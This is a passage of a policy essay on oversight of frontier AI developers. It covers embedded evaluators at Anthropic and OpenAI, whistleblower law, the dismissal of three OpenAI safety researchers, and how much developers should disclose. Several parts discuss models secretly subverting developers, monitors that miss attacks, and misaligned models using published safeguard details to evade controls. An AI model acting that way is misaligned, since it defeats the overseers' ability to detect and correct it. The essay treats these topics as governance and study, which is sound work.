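Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

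A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Reuters reports that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, which include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Faculty doesn't appear to meet the condition on commercial ties, because its parent company, Accenture, has a stake in Anthropic's success. This matters even if nobody lies. If Accenture earns money by helping customers use Claude, a damaging report about Claude would hurt its own sales, and a manager there might assign fewer people to the awkward part of the investigation. Accountants have faced this problem for decades, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies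 they audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also poses a difficulty, because it states that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but being able to survive without them is a low standard of independence.

Still, there is a case for using Faculty. Anthropic wants it to test models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. If Faculty publishes its methods, others can repeat many of those tests and would probably expose a biased result eventually. Nobody can repeat a judgement about whether an executive acted reasonably, so commercial ties would do much more damage to that kind of assessment.

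METR avoids the problem of fees by raising its own money. According to CNBC (2026), METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic said in September that METR and other non-profits planned to use their own funding for pilots of embedded evaluation. But METR still needs the companies to give it access. METR and Redwood admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got.

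Anthropic thinks funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would reduce their reliance on company fees, but a company that still chose its evaluator could choose a lenient one. California has started to build an alternative. In September, Governor Newsom signed one bill creating a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a state register of AI auditors.

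### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators on 16 November, under signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. Each evaluator's access depends on its assignment.

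Apollo has the most clearly defined job. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs of what OpenAI and Apollo call subversion, when models secretly work against their developer's intentions. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

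External researchers working inside OpenAI can examine code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable.

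METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions, and will decide what to investigate there and how. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November had not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment covers less than METR had proposed.

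Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right things. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire specialises in working out what happens inside a model. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

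### Publishing what employees say

Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose Tamarack had an evaluator on these terms, and the safety lead told it about the chief executive's telephone call and said that the testers got nine days when they should have had twenty-one. The evaluator could confirm the testing time from the test logs and publish it without asking anyone. No document records the call, so the evaluator would have to ask Tamarack to attest to her account of it, and the chief executive would have a strong interest in the answer.

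The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees misremember things, pass on rumours and sometimes bear grudges, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before the public reads it. A statement that OpenAI has formally vouched for is also more useful to a regulator than an employee's casual remark. For technical questions, the rule may do very little harm, because there's usually a log or a data file to check.

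Relying on the company's attestation is a much bigger problem when the question is how people behaved, because evaluators need witnesses mainly for events that left no documents. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI should decline to attest to a false story and might prefer not to attest to a true but embarrassing one. Once Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody has raised the subject, which in a small team may be enough to identify the source.

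OpenAI also controls which conversations take place. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who wants to report something about a superior would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge.

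### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the outside assessors over time. It says it worked out the procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

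With a defined scope of four claims and four months, six people will probably reach some definite conclusions, whereas they may produce a vague report if they can look at anything. An agreed list of questions also makes it easier for readers to notice if one goes unanswered.

The critics mostly accept that the four projects are worthwhile but complain that OpenAI promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's talk of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants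 to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows first-hand how it dealt with evaluators. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the promise itself. Unlike ordinary employees, these evaluators can't read the company's messages or talk to a colleague without first telling management. The agreements still have some value and may improve, but OpenAI's position would be easier to defend if it said that it had decided against employee-level access and explained why.

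### The terms compared

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In it, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's terms come close on interviews, because employees can speak to METR without going through a gatekeeper. Apollo's terms fall well short. The record on timeliness is short and mixed. OpenAI's summer pilot ended on 11 August, and the public summary appeared ten weeks later, on 22 October. METR's November report on Anthropic described conditions in October, so its evidence was still recent. Both companies do fairly well on disclosing limits, since METR and Apollo can each explain how redactions affected their conclusions. In Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR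 promises to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What it may see | Whom it may question | Who sets the agenda | What it may publish | Who pays, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what risk teams see, minus customer data, privileged material and architecture | Employees generally | METR | Risks, incidents and practices; no veto, but redactions it may dispute | METR's own funds, as planned in September; Amodei promised permanent access |
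| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Narrow scope set beforehand | Only what Anthropic approves | Unclear; one review at a time |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Unclear | Unsettled in September | Anthropic pays; length unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and data | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Four agreed claims | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence; attestation rule | Payment unclear; four months |
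| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | Unclear | METR, within that run | Findings, after redaction | Payment and length unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and supporting documents | Researchers who can provide context | Agreed scope | Findings, except on internal-only models | Payment unclear; six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Unclear | Mainly OpenAI's research needs | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Payment and length unclear |

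All seven arrangements are voluntary, so either company could decline to renew one after an unwelcome report. Amodei's November essay includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and a law could remove the companies' option to decline.

Google, Meta and xAI have made vaguer public commitments. They promised in the White House Accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they can keep that promise without letting one work inside the company. Musk's public response to Amodei's essay was "Dario is right", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Neither response settles what an evaluator at those companies could see or publish.

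### Checking whether executives follow their own policies

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the only one of the seven whose announced terms clearly cover this. METR has the right to publish on the company's "practices", so it should be able to ask the responsible staff whether Anthropic kept a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and report the answer. It could also compare an early draft of a risk assessment with the published version and ask who made any changes to the conclusion. METR has the access to do both, but its main report so far was about the pace of research.

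Even so, evaluators with the same access as the risk teams can see only what those teams can see, which may not include the board's papers or the chief executive's messages. The exclusion of privileged information could also matter. If somebody at Anthropic made an allegation like Mira Murati's, about what the company's lawyers had decided, METR could ask what the executive had said but probably couldn't see the lawyers' advice.

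Mowshowitz objects that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks, with information on how test results influence release decisions. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have raised questions about who noticed a problem and what they did next, but its agreement with OpenAI focuses on a single training run.

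The gap became obvious the same week, when California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having "an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. Apollo could spend four productive months at OpenAI without learning whether that was true, because nobody has asked it to find out. Bonta's lawyers can seek messages and sworn testimony that would help settle the question.

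At Tamarack, an evaluator with Apollo's terms and an agreed question about monitoring would find the 7% miss rate but might not learn that the safety lead had asked for a delay. If the safety lead weren't on the approved list, she would have to notify the company before telling the evaluator about her memo. Under the terms METR had at Anthropic, she could hand the memo to the evaluator in person.

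## Safety staff who speak to outsiders

Permission to hand a memo to an evaluator is worth little to Tamarack's safety lead if she could lose her job for using it. How well the law protects her depends on what she is trying to do and whom she tells. She has four main options:

- She could report a violation. If Tamarack's framework promised three weeks of attacks, she could tell California's attorney general that the company broke the promise.
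- She could warn of a lawful danger. If the framework let the chief executive shorten the tests, he broke no rule, but she may still think the release could get people killed.
- She could answer an evaluator whom Tamarack has invited in and who asks why the tests stopped after nine days.
- She could resign and tell the public.

The law protects safety staff most when they report a violation and least when they answer an outside evaluator's questions, even though their employer arranges only the conversation with the evaluator.

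### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the Vox report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI removed them from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them.

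Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote as he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. An overseer could check the complaint about computing power against the company's records of who used its computers.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. Six of them withheld their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes them. They also argued that ordinary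 whistleblower law was not enough, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using people's earned shares to punish such criticism.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
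3. Let current and former staff raise concerns publicly too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the second request. The fourth request is the hardest for an employer to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

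The following month, there were reports that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels and say who received the reports.

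### What the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act. A large developer must follow its own framework, so this protection would apply to a covered employee who reported that Tamarack had cut short a promised test.

The Act also protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tamarack's safety lead could easily show that the monitor missed 7% of attacks, but she might struggle to show a danger on that scale.

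SB 53 protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or independent evaluators. Contractors and most engineers outside safety work aren't covered employees, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or a supervisor.

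Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and every quarter they must show each report to officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the safety lead sued over retaliation, she would have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. Tamarack would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

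In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it applies only to breaches of law, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that the AI Act permits. A researcher in San Francisco might also find it hard to use against an American employer. The voluntary Code of Practice goes a little further, since its description of a healthy risk culture includes not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

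American federal law has no equivalent written for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or a supervisor about a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and would bar employers from making staff sign those rights away. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

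Trade-secret law also treats illegal and merely dangerous conduct differently. A 2016 federal act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures made to warn of a lawful danger or to answer an evaluator.

A former employee no longer has a job to lose, but usually still owes the company confidentiality and can be sued for breaking it, so a general warning is much safer than a specific one. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and the warning went viral. The public learned something important about what those researchers believed, but the warning didn't include a specific decision that an overseer could check.

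### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic directly addressed one point from the "Right to Warn" letter by promising that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 contained no such promise.

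These documents deal mainly with complaints, and a researcher who answers an evaluator's question may have no complaint. Anthropic's October terms with METR addressed that situation by listing what staff may not share. OpenAI's staff seem to have had much less guidance during the Hugging Face investigation that summer. Three of them later wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time".

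### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Those three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation with Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff called in several employees, including three safety researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist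 at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

Neither side appears to dispute that sequence. They disagree about the reasons.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI complained in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking.

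Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. They say that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI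 had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so outsiders can only guess what Wang did wrong.

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, but his statement doesn't cover what the researchers told him. No outsider has published an independent check of OpenAI's findings, the rules in force that summer, or the messages. If the missing messages can't be recovered, the setting that made the researchers look suspicious may also have deleted evidence that could have cleared them.

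Some evidence suggests that OpenAI doesn't simply fire its critics. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to slow down frontier AI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak as writing that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But outspoken employees can keep their jobs for a long time and still lose them once they deal closely with outsiders. OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says it told him exactly what he had done wrong, which he describes as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The public can at least judge whether that deserved dismissal, whereas the public evidence in the 2026 case isn't enough to establish OpenAI's motive.

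On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman a letter with eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Neither OpenAI's answers nor a lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public. The letter had no legal force, though a committee of the next Congress could issue subpoenas.

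Citing The New York Times, Casar and his colleagues also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was testing its newest models without monitoring them properly. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

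California's lawsuit may reveal more. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means it still has to prove them. Korbak and Balesni would be obvious witnesses, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't excuse them from testifying under subpoena.

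### How fear affects an evaluator's work

Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues worry the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. The evidence for a chilling effect is mostly second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, so nobody can say how many employees have stopped speaking up.

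A few employees staying silent may be enough to hide a mistake from overseers. If only one of the roughly 15 employees METR interviewed at Anthropic had known that an official answer was wrong, and had said "nothing to add" out of caution, METR would probably have missed the mistake, because it could not have told that reply from an honest one.

Permission to speak to an outsider can easily become unclear when the outsider's role changes, as Greenblatt's did. He had drafted a public-interest proposal asking companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. METR then contracted him to help read the Hugging Face logs, and later hired him. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a similar proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt over the logs. An employee and a security officer could reasonably have disagreed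 about whether permission to discuss one subject with Greenblatt covered the other.

Clear rules would help with this, but they might also forbid the most important conversation. Anthropic's staff know they can't discuss model architectures with METR, because the company has put that topic off limits. But the safety question the three researchers had been raising was whether to adopt an architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

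### The case for confidentiality

A single conversation can lose a developer an expensive technical lead, and it can harm the public if the information goes to a more reckless competitor. OpenAI's fears of spying are plausible. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the Signal story, a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Even the dismissed researchers said The Information's article had undermined their work, because they were trying to persuade companies not to develop models that humans can't monitor.

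An employer also has to be able to investigate leaks. If staff discuss sensitive work in disappearing messages on personal phones, the company can't tell a careful researcher from a careless one. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They are a reasonable way to protect messages from thieves, but a poor way to keep records of contact with an auditor.

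Publishing the reasons for a dismissal can be unfair to the employee and legally risky for the company. Mowshowitz, who is suspicious of OpenAI, accepts that this might explain its silence. But if the dismissed employees' account is right, OpenAI also withheld the details from them, which these concerns don't explain.

Developers have a much stronger case for keeping designs secret than for keeping decisions secret. Tamarack's safety lead would reveal nothing that could help a competitor build a better model if she told an evaluator that the tests stopped after nine days and that she had asked for a delay. The same is true of the OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about monitoring. A developer could keep architectures secret and still let staff speak freely about who approved a release, what they had heard beforehand and who objected. The two kinds of information become hard to separate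 only when the design is itself the safety decision, as in the dispute over hidden reasoning.

### Remedies against retaliation

The simplest remedy is written permission to answer an evaluator's questions. Before the evaluator arrives, the company could give every employee a page listing the evaluator's staff, the subjects employees may and may not discuss, and the approved ways to communicate. The company would also promise in writing that nobody will suffer for an honest answer within those limits. This might have prevented the confusion over Signal. The main weakness is that a company determined to get rid of someone can find another rule they have broken.

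Private interviews protect staff while they are speaking, but less so afterwards. California law generally stops employers from demanding workers' personal messages, but it makes an exception for messages reasonably relevant to a misconduct investigation. A company that suspects a leak can therefore ask about conversations meant to be private. The evaluator could instead provide a channel that management can't read and that keeps every message. This record would be opened only if a dispute arises, and only by someone both sides trust. Apollo's attestation rule at OpenAI makes such a record even more useful.

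When an employee and a company disagree about whether a document is too secret to share, a neutral recipient such as a retired judge could read it and decide. In American intelligence agencies, whose secrets are at least as sensitive, an employee can similarly take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who assesses it before it goes to Congress. In 2019, however, the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump from Congress for weeks, although the inspector general had found it credible. A neutral recipient at an AI developer would therefore need the right to pass material on without an executive's consent.

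Someone outside management could also review the dismissal of any employee who works with evaluators or has raised a safety concern. Nuclear power offers a partial model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises operators to check proposed dismissals for signs of retaliation before carrying them out, and it can send a "chilling effect letter" to an operator whose staff seem afraid to speak up. At an AI developer, the reviewer could see the confidential evidence and publish only a short conclusion. During the review, the company could protect its secrets by suspending the employee on full pay and cutting off access to its systems, which would cost it a few weeks' salary.

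In the OpenAI case, a reviewer could compare the three with the other employees whom investigators called in. OpenAI would need a convincing explanation if others had used Signal with outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs, but its account would be much more credible if nobody else had done what the three did. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which was among the recipients of the researchers' letter, could commission such a review now. The review would carry more weight if it were done by someone OpenAI doesn't employ.

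Of these remedies, the review of dismissals would probably do the most to make staff willing to talk, because dismissal is the punishment they fear. It works best when staff also have written permission to talk, which gives the reviewer a rule to apply.

### Safety staff's own answerability

Even when safety staff are protected, overseers shouldn't take their word for everything. For example, whoever counted a missing answer as a "no" in Anthropic's staff survey should have to explain why.

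It would be a mistake to punish safety staff for risk judgments that turn out wrong. An assessor who might be fined for underestimating a risk would soon call every release dangerous, and executives would learn to ignore the warnings. It makes more sense to hold safety staff accountable for being honest and complete, which means reporting failed tests, stating their doubts and correcting any summary that misrepresents their work.

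Licensed engineers work under a stricter version of this duty. After two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design. A licence can also protect an engineer from her employer, since it gives her a good reason to refuse to sign. AI safety has no comparable profession, and a licensing board would have few settled standards to enforce. But a simple duty not to mislead overseers could be introduced before such a board exists.

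Tamarack's published summary leaves out its safety lead's advice to delay. Under that duty, she would have to disclose her advice if an evaluator asked, even if the chief executive preferred her not to. It would be unfair to impose that duty while her employer could still dismiss her for fulfilling it.

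## How much should be visible, and to whom

If Tamarack's safety lead could answer an overseer truthfully without losing her job, somebody would still have to decide where her answers went next. Arguments about whether developers should be "more transparent" tend to run together four choices:

- the audience, meaning who may see a record
- the detail, which can range from one line to every word
- the delay between the event and the disclosure
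- the permitted use, such as publishing the record, suing over it or fining someone

One rule would let a regulator read all of her two-page memo, in confidence, on release day. Another would let the public read a half-page summary five years later. The regulator might be able to stop the release, but the memo could leak from its offices, and the public would never learn whether anyone there had read it carefully. The summary would come too late to prevent anything, but it would give away few useful secrets by then, and outsiders could use it to judge both Tamarack and the regulator. A government could adopt both rules. The US Federal Reserve does something similar by publishing minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and transcripts after about five years.

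Proposals for AI developers also tend to give some audiences more detail than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and redacted or summarised versions to everyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers give some facts about their internal models to auditors and regulators first, then publish them after a short delay.

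Sharing information with only a small group can be unfair as well as uninformative. In August 2026, the White House went over its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

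A delay in disclosure needs an end date, or it can last forever. The U.S. Code sets one for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. When the NTSB helps with a foreign investigation, it must release its records once the other country issues a final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.

### Reasons for withholding information

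Developers give six main reasons for keeping records from outsiders. All six are legitimate, and a company could misuse any of them.

Training methods are the most obvious trade secrets to protect, but even a budget figure can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that if competitors learned of a large shift of computing power towards internal research, they could speed up their own. They suggest publishing normalised figures or broad summaries, and giving the rest to regulators or to third parties bound by non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

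Outsiders can be good at keeping secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its output. It also tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to leave sweeping comparisons between developers to official communications. Such rules may mean that the outsiders who know most about a company are among the least free to talk about it.

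The usual abuse of trade-secret protection is to stretch it to cover other information. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation let it redact anything non-public, which covers far more than trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A better rule would make the company explain what a competitor could do with the information to someone who can check the explanation.

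Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can't undo a theft, so there is a strong case for keeping weights on its own machines. But a record of the company's decisions rarely contains anything that would help someone steal them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates technical information as the highest security risk. It rates governance documents as a low risk and says that leaking them would mainly harm the company's reputation.

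Model evaluators may also need less access than they ask for. In three simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor could sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Access mattered most for catching a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Two of the three audits used small, simple models, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier systems.

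Information about safeguards is harder to handle. A list of the 14 attacks that beat Tamarack's monitor would help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues point out that misaligned models might also use such details to evade controls. The 7% miss rate would be much less useful to either. Tamarack could publish the rate and withhold the list until it has fixed the monitor. A company could misuse the security argument to withhold both, and this excuse would sound more plausible the worse its safeguards were.

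**Customer data.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company shouldn't expose this information in order to look open. An overseer studying executives seldom needs it. After a model has harmed users, an investigator can work from anonymised samples or ask the users for permission. A company could misuse customer privacy as a reason to withhold all logs of the incident, even when the affected customers want it investigated. It might also withhold its executives' own conversations with its models by classing them as user data.

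**Legal privilege.** Executives who expect their lawyers' advice to become public may stop asking for it and break laws they would otherwise have followed. American courts protect the advice but not the underlying facts, so Tamarack could withhold what its lawyers said about a safety review but not whether the review took place.

Legal privilege makes it harder for a company to be open with a regulator, because most American courts hold that showing privileged documents to one outsider gives up the protection against everyone, including people suing the company. Congress lets banks show such documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege elsewhere, and it could do the same for AI developers. A familiar abuse of privilege is to copy a lawyer into an ordinary email to keep it from being disclosed. In 2022, the US Justice Department accused Google of training its staff to do this,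 which Google denied. To check for such abuse, a judge or another neutral reader can review a sample of what a company withholds.

An engineer named in a public report about a dangerous model may receive threats at home. The company can publish job titles and give the names only to the overseer, though a title such as "head of safety" will usually identify someone if only one person holds it. Executives have a weaker claim to privacy when they act officially. A company that cited privacy to conceal who had approved a release would be misusing that claim, but the approver's health and family can normally stay out of the record.

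One reason to limit visibility is to protect candid discussion. People think aloud, put things badly and change their minds. If anything they write might appear in a newspaper, they may stop raising doubts, or raise them only by phone. The Freedom of Information Act lets US government agencies protect their own deliberations by withholding opinions and recommendations that preceded a decision, but usually not the facts. Since 2016, this protection has expired after 25 years.

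A developer could divide its records in the same way, but keep them confidential for a much shorter period. It would disclose test results and decisions early, and release the arguments about them later or to fewer people. But protecting deliberation is the easiest ground for confidentiality to abuse, because it covers most of what an overseer of executives wants to know, including any plans to mislead the board. The protection should therefore not apply after a serious incident or when there is credible evidence of deception.

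### The AI 2040 plan

AI 2040, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it aims to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until around 2040. It would also make public what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, but keep those that serve customers private.

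Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare four proposals and estimate how much of the progress in AI methods would leak from each:

| Proposal | What outsiders would see | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, including algorithms, code and documentation, almost at once | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, perhaps redacted; their auditors work inside guarded sites | About 47% |
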